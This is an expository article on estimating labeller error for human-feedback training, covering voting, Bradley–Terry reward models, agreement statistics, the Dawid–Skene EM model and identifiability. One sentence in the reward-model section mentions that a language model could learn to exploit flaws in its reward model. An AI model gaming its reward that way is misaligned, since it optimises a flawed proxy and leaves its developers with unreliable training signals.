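# Modelling human labellers as noisy sources: estimating labeller error and its limits for training on human feedback

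## What does it mean to treat a labeller as a noisy source?

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A labeller might record that a photograph shows a dog, or read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. The photograph or the pair of answers is called an item. ImageNet, an image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million labels from roughly 25,000 labellers, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a review of the field by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024). Developers of large language models also collect large numbers of human judgements to shape how those models respond.

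People who label the same item often disagree. One family of statistical methods handles this by treating each labeller as a noisy source, like an imprecise thermometer whose readings are the real temperature plus some error. With enough readings from enough thermometers, an engineer can estimate both the temperature and how accurate each thermometer is. In labelling, the counterpart of the temperature is the latent true label, the single correct answer that each item is assumed to have and that nobody observes directly.

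Treating a labeller as a noisy source assumes that each item has a latent true label, so a labeller who gives a different label has, by definition, made a mistake. This is a much more natural way to talk about whether a photograph shows a dog than about a choice between two poems. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves caution that a well-defined, objective truth does not always exist, giving medical diagnosis, sentiment analysis and artistic evaluation as examples.

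### Voting and its assumptions

The simplest way to combine conflicting labels is majority voting, which gives each item the label that most labellers chose. Suppose three labellers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such labellers, this rises to 83.7%. Majority voting achieves this improvement without anyone knowing the right answers.

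The gain from majority voting disappears if the three labellers copy from one another. The majority is then right 70% of the time, however many more copyists join them. If the labellers are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the vote does worse than any one of them, at 35.2%. The vote can also do worse than the best labeller when skill is unequal. If one labeller is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Weighted voting can fix this by counting the better labeller's vote more heavily, but it requires knowing which labeller is better. The Dawid–Skene model of 1979, the ancestor of most methods in this field, estimates each labeller's error rates from the labels themselves.

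Voting and its more elaborate successors lean on four assumptions, to differing degrees:

1. Each item has one true answer.
2. Labellers' errors are conditionally independent: given the true label, one labeller's mistake is unrelated to another's.
3. Most labellers do better than chance.
4. A labeller's error rate does not vary with the item, beyond its class.

Conditional independence means that, for an item whose true label is k, the probability of a particular set of labels is the product of each labeller's probability of giving the label they gave when the truth is k. Two labellers may still agree often, because both are responding to the same item. The assumption excludes shared causes of error, such as a misleading sentence in the instructions.

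The words "beyond its class" allow error rates to differ between classes, so a labeller may miss abusive comments more often than they wrongly flag harmless ones. But the assumption doesn't allow some abusive comments to be harder to spot than others, which in practice they plainly are. When errors turn out to be related to each other, or to depend on the item, a statistician can at least try a richer model of error. That doesn't help if the assumption of one true answer fails, as it can when the instructions allow more than one reasonable reading, because there is then no true answer for the model to estimate.

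### From preference comparisons to a trained model

Much of the human feedback that shapes language models comes as preference comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt and two responses, and records which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the method, that comparing two responses is often far easier than writing an ideal one.

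To turn such choices into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only show how responses to a prompt score relative to one another.

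A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, partly because it could otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, fits the language model to the comparisons in one stage, without a separate reward model. It does this by expressing the score in terms of the probabilities that the language model assigns to responses.

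The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for labeller error. It predicts that when two responses' scores differ by 1, labellers will pick the lower-scoring one 27% of the time, and less often as the gap widens. Difficulty therefore varies from item to item. As Liu and colleagues stress, the standard version also assumes that every labeller chooses by the same mechanism, so a careless labeller and a careful one have the same error rate on a given comparison. The Dawid–Skene model instead lets error rates vary between labellers but not between items of the same class. Neither model fits a dataset in which both kinds of variation matter.

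### How often labellers agree

Nobody observes the true labels, so the usual evidence about noise is how often labellers agree. Recent figures vary widely. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and agreed 71% of the time, even though they spent more than an hour on each comparison on average. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports close to 80% agreement among its human labellers on 300 samples. In *MKA* (2026), another test on professional tasks, experts agreed 99.8% of the time.

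The experts in *MKA* answered a narrower question than the experts in *GDPval*. They judged whether a piece of work met one specific criterion, pass or fail, after the researchers had selected criteria about facts, quantities and structure. The experts in *GDPval* chose the better of two whole pieces of work, so each had to decide how much weight to give accuracy against presentation. Since the *MKA* experts were not obviously more careful, an agreement rate reflects the question at least as much as the people answering it.

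People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their preference comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They made the same choice in 73.9% of cases where they had first recorded a strong preference and 58.6% where they had recorded a slight one. With only 75 repeated comparisons, the overall figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. Still, if people reproduce their own choices about two times in three, it would be surprising if different people agreed much more often on the same comparisons.

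Figures from the early years of the method are similar. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing two summaries agreed with each other 72% to 73% of the time, and the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed among themselves 73% of the time, give or take four points. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and their labellers, and describes it as poor. The researchers had chosen labellers for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them by agreement.

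Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, suggest that rates are this low because it is hard to give many labellers one common standard and because the two responses are often hard to tell apart. Clearer instructions might help with the first problem, but no instruction will separate two responses of equal quality.

### What an agreement rate hides

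If any two labellers agree 73% of the time on a task with two possible labels, that rate alone does not show how often people are wrong, because at least two quite different situations can produce it.

In one situation, the uniform-error account, every labeller errs at the same rate e on every item, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 73% means that (1 − e)² + e² = 0.73, which gives an error rate of about 16%. In the other situation, everybody labels the clear items correctly, and each labeller in effect flips a coin on the rest. If a share c of the items is clear, then c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.73, so 46% of the items are clear and 54% are coin flips. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) uses this kind of division between easy and hard items.

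The table shows the consequences. Its last two rows cover the case where the coin-flip items do have a true label, but the labellers cannot see it.

| | Uniform error of 16% | 46% clear items, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels agree | 73% | 73% |
| Three labels are unanimous | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Four labels are unanimous | 49.6% | 52.8% |
| One label is correct | 84% | 73% |
| The majority of three labels is correct | 93% | 73% |

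Taking a majority vote of three labels instead of using one removes more than half of the mistakes if error is uniform. It removes none under the coin-flip account, because the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip. Anyone deciding how to spend a labelling budget needs to know which account is closer to the truth, and they can't learn this from the agreement rate.

A third label per item does not help distinguish the accounts either. Three binary labels that are not unanimous must split two to one, so two of the three pairs disagree. The rate of unanimity is therefore 1 − 1.5 × 0.27 = 59.5%, whatever process produced the labels. The accounts imply different rates of unanimity only when each item has at least four labels, and with four the difference is about three percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes about a thousand items with four labels each.

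Few preference datasets have several labels per prompt. Anthropic's public HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons and one labeller per prompt, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). PRISM, a later dataset, has 1,500 labellers but also only one per prompt. Nobody can compute an agreement rate from data of this kind. The same paper introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which 2,582 prompts have at least ten labellers each, but its labellers choose among four responses, so the two-label arithmetic would need adapting.

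In the 2020 summarization work, a single label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time on a subset of the training data, and the majority of three labels matched it 77% of the time. If researchers and labellers err equally often, uniform error predicts a rise from 72% to about 78%, and the coin-flip account predicts no rise, so the result counts against the pure coin-flip account. But uniform error can't fully explain the data either, because agreement in the same project ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Both observations would fit if items varied in difficulty and labellers leaned one way on many of them without being unanimous. The rise also doesn't establish that the outvoted labellers were mistaken. A 16% minority on every item would produce the same counts whether those labellers slipped or preferred a different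 sort of summary.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman warned that labellers can agree on a hard item by chance, so keeping only unanimous items, as dataset builders often do, does not guarantee clean data. In the example above, 37% of the items on which two labellers agree (27 of every 73) are hard items where their coin flips happened to match. Requiring three unanimous labels lowers that share to 23%, and requiring four lowers it to 13%.

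### Correcting for chance

Two labellers who ignored the items and guessed would still agree sometimes, and more often when there are fewer labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If A is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label, then

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers choosing among four texts agreed about 60% of the time. After correcting for chance, that is about the same as 73% agreement on two-way comparisons. If labellers use the options equally often, chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two, so the kappas are 0.47 and 0.46.

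Kappa cannot distinguish between the two accounts in the table. Both have the same observed agreement and chance agreement, so both have a kappa of 0.46.

Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates. *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI models use remembered preferences, had two labellers check whether each of 200 pairs was a properly controlled comparison. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0.000. This happens when one labeller gives the same answer every time and the other departs from it once, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 99.5%. On another question, the same two labellers had slightly lower raw agreement but a kappa of 0.985. The sample for the first question had too few exceptions to show whether the labellers could recognise one, so the zero kappa is not evidence of careless work.

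Published kappas for preference data depend heavily on how researchers filtered the labels first, and a kappa calculated after disagreements have been removed is a poor guide to how much people disagreed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons, using a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and then dropped comparisons on which even those three were far apart. They attribute the high figure to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept every label in two other datasets and obtained 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The published kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset filtered in the same way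 as HelpSteer3-Preference, is 0.878. Filtering cannot explain all of the gap between 0.389 and 0.878, because the first figure comes from differences between separate helpfulness scores and the second from direct comparisons.

Small unfiltered samples give middling kappa values. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer, reports a kappa of 0.48 on 50 pairs of responses, with three labellers judging which response was more helpful and ties allowed. It also reports, as reassurance, that all three labellers chose different options on only one pair. This is weak evidence of agreement, because three people choosing at random among three options would avoid a complete split 78% of the time.

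No agreement statistic, even one corrected for chance, can show whether the labels are right. In *TaP*, language models acting as labellers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. Their agreement would be high whether they were more accurate than the people or shared the same mistakes. Low agreement between individual labellers, in turn, does not rule out accurate combined labels. If 25 independent labellers are each right 70% of the time on a balanced binary task, any two of them agree on 58% of items and have a kappa of 0.16, yet their majority is right about 98% of the time. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient to ensure high-quality labels, and recommend estimating a probabilistic model of the labelling process.

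## How are error rates estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Anyone who has the right answers can find a labeller's error rate by counting mistakes, but in medicine the right answers are often missing. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined standard of truth. They point out that treating the most senior clinician's answers as the truth biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. Suppose a senior and a junior clinician each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree 82% of the time, so a statistician who assumes the senior is always right will estimate the junior's error rate at 18%, when it is really 10%.

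Dawid and Skene (1979) faced this problem with patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their data, as described in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020), came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, using a standard form for each patient. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated each form once. This produced 315 ratings, with no record of any patient's true category.

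One could count each anaesthetist's errors if the patients' true categories were known, or work out each patient's most probable category if the error rates were known, but neither was known. Dawid and Skene started from a guess at the categories, used it to estimate the error rates, used those to improve the guess, and repeated this until the estimates stopped changing.

### The Dawid–Skene model

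The model has two sets of unknown numbers. The class frequency π(k) is the share of items whose hidden true label is k. Each labeller has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for every true label and a column for every label the person might report. The entry θ(j, k, l) is the probability that labeller j reports l when the true label is k. An anaesthetist who tends to rate sick patients as healthier than they are has a different matrix from one who tends to rate patients as sicker than they are, even if both are right equally often.

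Under the model, each item's true label is a random draw from the class frequencies. Each labeller's answer is then a random draw from the row of their matrix for that true label, independently of what the other labellers answer. If x(i, j) is the label that labeller j gave item i, the probability of the whole dataset is

P(all labels) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ π(k) ∏ⱼ θ(j, k, x(i, j))

where ∏ means "multiply" and Σ means "add". For a single item, the formula takes each possible true label in turn and multiplies its frequency by the probability that the labellers would answer as they did if that label were the truth. It adds these products up, because nobody knows which label is the true one, and then multiplies across items. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood when they treat π and θ as the unknowns. The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of π and θ that make it as large as possible.

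There are many of these values to estimate. With four categories, each of the four rows in a labeller's matrix has three free entries, because the row must sum to 1. The matrices for five anaesthetists therefore have 60 free entries, and the class frequencies add three more. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, the total grows with the number of labellers times the square of the number of classes. For a task with 100 classes, a single labeller's matrix has 9,900 free entries.

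### Expectation–maximization

No formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimates directly, so Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. EM starts with a guess for the probability q(i, k) that item i truly has label k. A natural choice is the share of the item's labellers who gave it label k.

The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. An item with an 85% chance of belonging to class 1 counts as 0.85 of an item in that class. With N items, the updated class frequencies and confusion matrices are

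π(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ q(i, k)

θ(j, k, l) = (sum of q(i, k) over the items that j labelled l) / (sum of q(i, k) over all the items that j labelled)

The expectation step then uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities for each item:

q(i, k) = π(k) ∏ⱼ θ(j, k, x(i, j)) / Σₘ π(m) ∏ⱼ θ(j, m, x(i, j))

The numerator is the term for label k in the likelihood, and the denominator is the sum of these terms over every possible label m, so the probabilities for an item sum to 1. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the same formulas for a newer use, with several language models as the labellers.

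Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure". However, it may stop at a local maximum, where the likelihood is lower than the highest possible value. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, stress that the result can depend on where the procedure starts.

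Unlike a majority vote, the model gives a probability for each category as well as a best label for every item. When Pullin and colleagues fitted a version of the model to the anaesthetists' ratings, most patients fell into one category with near certainty, but the third patient had a 61% chance of being in category 2 and a 39% chance of being in category 1.

### One pass by hand

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler version of the model. Suppose there are two equally common labels, 0 and 1, and each labeller has an accuracy p that is the same for both. Gao and Zhou analyse this version, often called the one-coin model because whether each answer is right is determined as if by flipping one biased coin.

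Labellers A, B and C label the same five items 0 or 1. The answers for each item, in the order A, B, C, are 111, 110, 001, 000 and 100. The starting guess for each item is the share of labellers who answered 1.

| Answers of A, B, C | Starting probability of 1 | Probability of 1 after one update |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 110 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 001 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 000 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
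| 100 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

A labeller's estimated accuracy is the average probability that their answers are right. Labeller A answered 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Under the starting guess, those answers are right with probability 1, 0.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.33, which average 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.80 for B and 0.67 for C.

Updating the items is easiest with odds. An accuracy of 0.73 (11/15 before rounding) means that A is right 2.75 times for every mistake. The odds for B are 4 and for C they are 2. On the item with answers 110, A and B answered 1 and C answered 0, so the odds in favour of 1 are 2.75 × 4 / 2 = 5.5, or a probability of 0.85, up from 0.67 from a simple vote count. On the last item, only A answered 1, so the odds of 1 are 2.75 / (4 × 2) = 0.34, or a probability of 0.26.

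Averaging again with the new probabilities gives accuracies of 0.77 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.59 for C. C's estimate has fallen because C disagreed with both of the others on two items, and the estimated answers to those items are now more certain than they were at the start. The three accuracy estimates have moved further apart even though nobody has supplied any correct answers.

### Too few labels

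If the passes continue, B's estimated accuracy reaches 0.96 after six updates and keeps rising towards 1, while A's and C's settle at 0.80 and 0.60. The procedure ends up estimating that B is perfect from only five items, because on every item at least one other labeller gave the same answer as B.

The data do not justify this conclusion. Suppose instead that A is the perfect labeller, B is right 80% of the time and C is right 40% of the time. The labels on the five items are exactly as likely under this solution, and the two solutions infer different answers only for the last item. EM converged to the solution in which B is perfect because the starting guess favoured B. More items would usually break such a tie, but in some cases even unlimited data would not, which is the problem of identifiability.

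EM also gets stuck if it estimates B's accuracy as exactly 1. Any answer that contradicts B then gets probability zero, however many people chose it. The updated item probabilities match B's answers, so the next estimate of B's accuracy is 1 again. An estimate of 0 gets stuck in the same way, with B's answers reversed. Gao and Zhou avoid this by keeping each accuracy estimate a small distance away from 0 and 1. They show that when the true accuracies are not extreme and there are enough items, their version and ordinary EM very probably give identical results from the same starting values.

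A more common remedy is a prior, which expresses a mild belief about labellers before anyone looks at the data. In the default settings of Pullin and colleagues' software, the prior has roughly the weight of eight imaginary ratings for each true label, 60% of them correct. For a labeller with a single accuracy, this adds 4.8 correct answers and 3.2 mistakes to the count. Someone who is right on all five items then gets an estimate of 9.8/13, or 75%. Someone who is right on all 500 gets 99.4%, because the prior matters less as evidence builds up. If every pass of the worked example includes these imaginary ratings, the accuracies of A, B and C settle at about 0.63, 0.65 and 0.59, which are cautious estimates because five items provide little evidence.

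Large datasets can have the same problem in their rare classes. Pullin and colleagues' results place only one of the 45 patients in the fourth category of health. Four of the five anaesthetists rated that patient once, so a single rating provides almost all the data on how each of them rates such patients. Without a prior, the row for that category in each of their confusion matrices would be close to a 1 and three 0s. With the default prior, one correct rating gives an estimated accuracy of 64% for the category, slightly above the 60% the prior assumed.

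Variants of the model can also reduce the number of unknowns. One gives each labeller a single accuracy for each true label and assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels, which cuts the 12 free numbers per anaesthetist to four. Pullin and colleagues warn that it can misjudge very inaccurate labellers. A hierarchical variant keeps the full matrices but assumes that they resemble one another, so the estimates for someone with few labels are pulled towards those of the group. According to Pullin and colleagues, this variant generally predicted labels better than the original model in the 2018 work that introduced it.

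For the single-accuracy model, Gao and Zhou show that with many labellers and many items, the error in an estimated accuracy is about the same as if mistakes were counted against the true labels. If a labeller is right 80% of the time and has labelled 100 items, the estimate would have a standard error of four percentage points. With five items, the standard error would be 18 points even if the true labels were known.

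### Error rates as voting weights

The expectation step is a form of weighted voting. With two equally common labels and one accuracy per labeller, taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

log(q / (1 − q)) = Σⱼ ± log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ))

Here q is the probability that the true label is 1, and the sign is plus for labellers who answered 1 and minus for those who answered 0. The weight of each labeller's vote is the log-odds that the labeller is right.

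A labeller who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 and a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41. If the 90% labeller says 1 and two 60% labellers say 0, the odds in favour of 1 are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so label 1 has a probability of 0.8 even though most of the labellers chose 0. It would take six 60% labellers to outweigh the 90% labeller. In the earlier example with these three accuracies, majority voting was right 79.2% of the time. Weighted voting is right 90% of the time because it always gives the best labeller's answer.

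A labeller who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote for 1 counts as evidence for 0.

With full confusion matrices, the weight of an answer depends on which label the person gave, which no single measure of reliability can capture. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, write the Dawid–Skene rule as a score for each possible true label k. The score is log π(k) plus the log θ(j, k, l) of every answer received, where π(k) is the prior probability of label k and θ(j, k, l) is the probability that labeller j answers l when the true label is k. For example, a moderator might catch half of all abusive comments and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. A flag from this moderator multiplies the odds that a comment is abusive by 0.50/0.02 = 25, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is harmless by only 0.98/0.50,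 or about 2.

*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in the early 1980s that a suitably weighted majority vote is optimal. The proof applies to weights based on labellers' true error rates, but in practice the weights are based on estimates. In its experiments, *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) applies one voting formula twice, once with error rates counted against known true labels and once with Dawid–Skene estimates, and treats the estimated version as an approximation to the ideal.

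Weights often don't change the chosen label. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* studies the conditions under which majority voting gives the same labels as the ideal rule. With three labellers and two equally common labels, the two methods agree whenever no labeller's weight exceeds the sum of the other two. If two labellers are equally accurate, a third who is right 90% of the time can overrule them only if each is right less than 75% of the time. Above 75%, the error rates affect how confident one should be in the label, but not the label itself. In the worked example, all five items keep their majority label through every pass.

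### Does it beat majority voting?

Gao and Zhou give the theoretical case for the Dawid–Skene approach. They measure the quality of a group by averaging (2p − 1)² over its members, a quantity that is 0 for a labeller who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If this average is v and there are n labellers, the share of wrong labels is at most about exp(−nv/2), so it falls exponentially as n grows. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the exponent. The guarantee assumes that every labeller labels every item and that the number of items m is at least n² log m, which for 20 labellers means more than 3,200 items. Their starting guess also requires one label to be more common than the other.

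They then compare the two methods when most labellers are useless, using an example in which 100 of 10,000 labellers are always right and the rest flip coins. A majority vote is wrong on about 16% of items, because the chance imbalance among the coin flips is about as large as the experts' combined vote. With ten experts, it is wrong on about 46%. A method that identifies the experts from their agreement with one another makes almost no mistakes in the first case, and in the second its error still shrinks exponentially as the number of experts grows.

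Gao and Zhou describe a task with two types of item and two equal groups of labellers. Each group is right 80% of the time on its own type and guesses on the other. The Dawid–Skene model cannot represent this pattern, because it assumes that a labeller's error rates do not vary within a class. If one type of item is rare, the labellers who understand it seem to guess nearly all the time, so the model gives their votes almost no weight.

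An example shows how easily this could escape notice. Suppose there are 11 labellers in each group and 1% of the items are of the rare type. Majority voting is right on about 93% of the items of either type. If the Dawid–Skene weights reflect each labeller's average accuracy, the weighted vote is right on 99% of the common items but only 50% of the rare ones. It still looks like the better method, because its overall accuracy is about 98%. Gao and Zhou prove that, as the number of labellers grows, the error rate of majority voting shrinks exponentially but that of the Dawid–Skene method does not. Majority voting is more robust here because it counts every labeller's vote equally.

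Simulations let researchers measure the difference when the model's assumptions hold. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated 12 labellers and 1,500 items with two labels. Five labellers had accuracies between 85% and 97%, five between 58% and 72%, and two between 35% and 50%. In one version, every labeller's accuracy was ten percentage points below their overall accuracy on positive items and ten points above it on negative items. The table gives the share of items that ended up with the right label, averaged over 60 runs.

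| Simulated labellers | Labels per item | Majority voting | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy on both classes | 3 | 0.812 | 0.882 |
| Same accuracy on both classes | 7 | 0.910 | 0.970 |
| Worse on positive items | 3 | 0.794 | 0.881 |
| Worse on positive items | 7 | 0.868 | 0.975 |

With three labels per item, making errors more common in one class than the other lowers majority voting's accuracy by almost two percentage points. It barely affects the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates a separate error rate for each class. Without the two labellers who do no better than chance, and with errors equally common in both classes, Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority voting shrinks to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

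These conditions favour the Dawid–Skene method. The simulated labellers err independently, all items of a class are equally hard, and even with only three labels per item, each labeller provides about 375 labels from which to estimate their error rates. The experiment therefore shows how much the method can improve results when its assumptions hold.

Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler weighting rule from a working system. It raised a labeller's weight by 0.1 each time they agreed with the consensus, lowered it by 0.1 each time they disagreed, and capped it at 2. With three labels per item, the rule scored the same as majority voting. Anyone who agreed with the consensus more often than not rose to the cap, so good and mediocre labellers ended with equal weights. Log-odds weights avoid this because they depend on how often a person is right.

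Better labels helped one of the two classifiers that Beskorovainyi trained. With three simulated labels per item, the classifier that reads short sequences of characters scored 0.973 (where 1 is perfect) after training on Dawid–Skene labels and 0.956 after training on majority labels. The classifier that reads whole words scored 0.952 with either. These scores don't show whether reliability weights help when the labels are preference comparisons.

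Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) wrote in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* that there was still no dominant method for inferring true labels, some forty years after Dawid and Skene. They also noted that simulated labellers often spread their mistakes evenly over all the wrong answers, whereas people confuse particular classes, such as similar breeds of dog. They collected 2,680 labels from 67 people to measure these confusions, and found that labelling methods looked better when the simulated mistakes were evenly spread than when they were realistic.

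Their own experiments, which simulated labellers from those measured confusions, also show that a Dawid–Skene model can do poorly when images have few labels. On about 125,000 images in 100 classes, with roughly one label per image, the model got 46.9% of the images right using only the labels, while a method that also used an image classifier's predictions got 87.4% right. An image with one label gives the model no disagreement to learn from, and for an image with no labels the model can only fall back on the class frequencies, whereas a classifier can still use the image itself.

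Majority voting is hard to improve on when labellers are numerous and skilled. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses it to combine the labels of eleven language models, and cites earlier comparisons in which it outperformed Dawid–Skene and other probabilistic models in groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate labellers. This is plausible, because majority voting leaves few mistakes to correct in such groups, and estimating a confusion matrix for each labeller adds error. But language models may well make the same mistakes as each other, in which case adding more models helps less. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the Dawid–Skene model when labellers have different patterns of error.

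The 1979 Dawid–Skene model remains a standard point of comparison. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tests its new method against Dawid–Skene, majority voting and two later alternatives, GLAD and MACE. GLAD adds a difficulty parameter for each item. MACE assumes that a labeller either gives the true label or produces noise, which suits data where some people click through without looking.

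## When can the right answers be recovered from the labels alone?

A model is identifiable if no two different sets of parameter values predict exactly the same frequency for every pattern of labels. If two sets do, even unlimited data cannot distinguish them. EM still returns an answer in that case, but its output does not show that another answer fits just as well.

### Solving for three accuracies

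The simplest case has two equally common labels, coded +1 and −1. Each labeller has a single accuracy p and makes mistakes independently of the others. Let b = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect labeller, 0 for one who guesses and negative for one who does worse than chance.

If two labellers' labels for an item are multiplied together, the product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the average product is

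p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) − p1(1 − p2) − (1 − p1)p2 = (2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1) = b1b2

Anyone can estimate this average from the labels alone, but one pair of labellers is not enough to find both accuracies. If two labellers agree on 58% of items, then b1b2 = 0.16. Accuracies of 90% and 60% would produce this figure, and so would 70% and 70%. A third labeller adds two more pairs, which makes three equations for three unknowns:

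b1² = (b1b2)(b1b3) / (b2b3)

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, so the values of b are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average products are 0.16 for each pair that includes labeller 1 and 0.04 for the other pair. The formula gives b1² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so b1 is 0.8 and labeller 1's accuracy is 0.9. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses triplet methods like this to estimate the accuracies of label sources without EM's repeated passes.

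The formula fails if labeller 3 guesses at random, because both products that involve labeller 3 are then zero, leaving only one equation for the other two labellers. Labellers who are only slightly better than chance make the estimates very imprecise. In the example, the two weaker labellers agree on 52% of items. With 1,000 items, the standard error of that rate is 1.6 percentage points, so the observed rate could easily fall below 50%, and the formula would then give a negative value for b1². Estimating labeller 1's accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points would take about 60,000 items, compared with about 225 if the right answers were known. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) gives a general bound on the error, which quadruples when every labeller's margin over 50% is halved.

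### Why labels can come out reversed

The formula gives b1² but not the sign of b1. Reversing the sign of every b changes none of the products, so accuracies of p and 1 − p fit the labels equally well. For example, two people who are each right 70% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 30% of the time.

Mazzetto and colleagues determine the sign by assuming that every labeller does better than chance, but a weaker assumption is enough. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) points out that if errors are conditionally independent, knowing whether one labeller is better or worse than chance tells us the same about the others, because the sign of each product shows whether two labellers are both better or both worse than chance.

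Without such knowledge, the usual choice is the solution in which most labellers beat chance. This goes wrong if most of them don't. Suppose two of three labellers misread the instructions and usually mark the worse response, so they are right 30% of the time, while the third is right 80% of the time. Accuracies of 70%, 70% and 20% fit the labels equally well, and would be the usual choice because two of the three beat chance. Choosing them reverses every inferred label, so the combined labels are wrong on 83% of items instead of right on 83%, as they would be with the true accuracies.

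### Unequal classes and more than two labels

Classes are rarely equally common, and a labeller's accuracy often differs between them. With two classes and three labellers, the unknowns are the share of one class and each labeller's accuracy on each class, seven in all. The three labellers can vote in eight patterns, whose frequencies sum to 1, so the data supply seven equations. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, solve these equations exactly, provided every pattern occurs at least once. They find two solutions, which differ only in which class is which.

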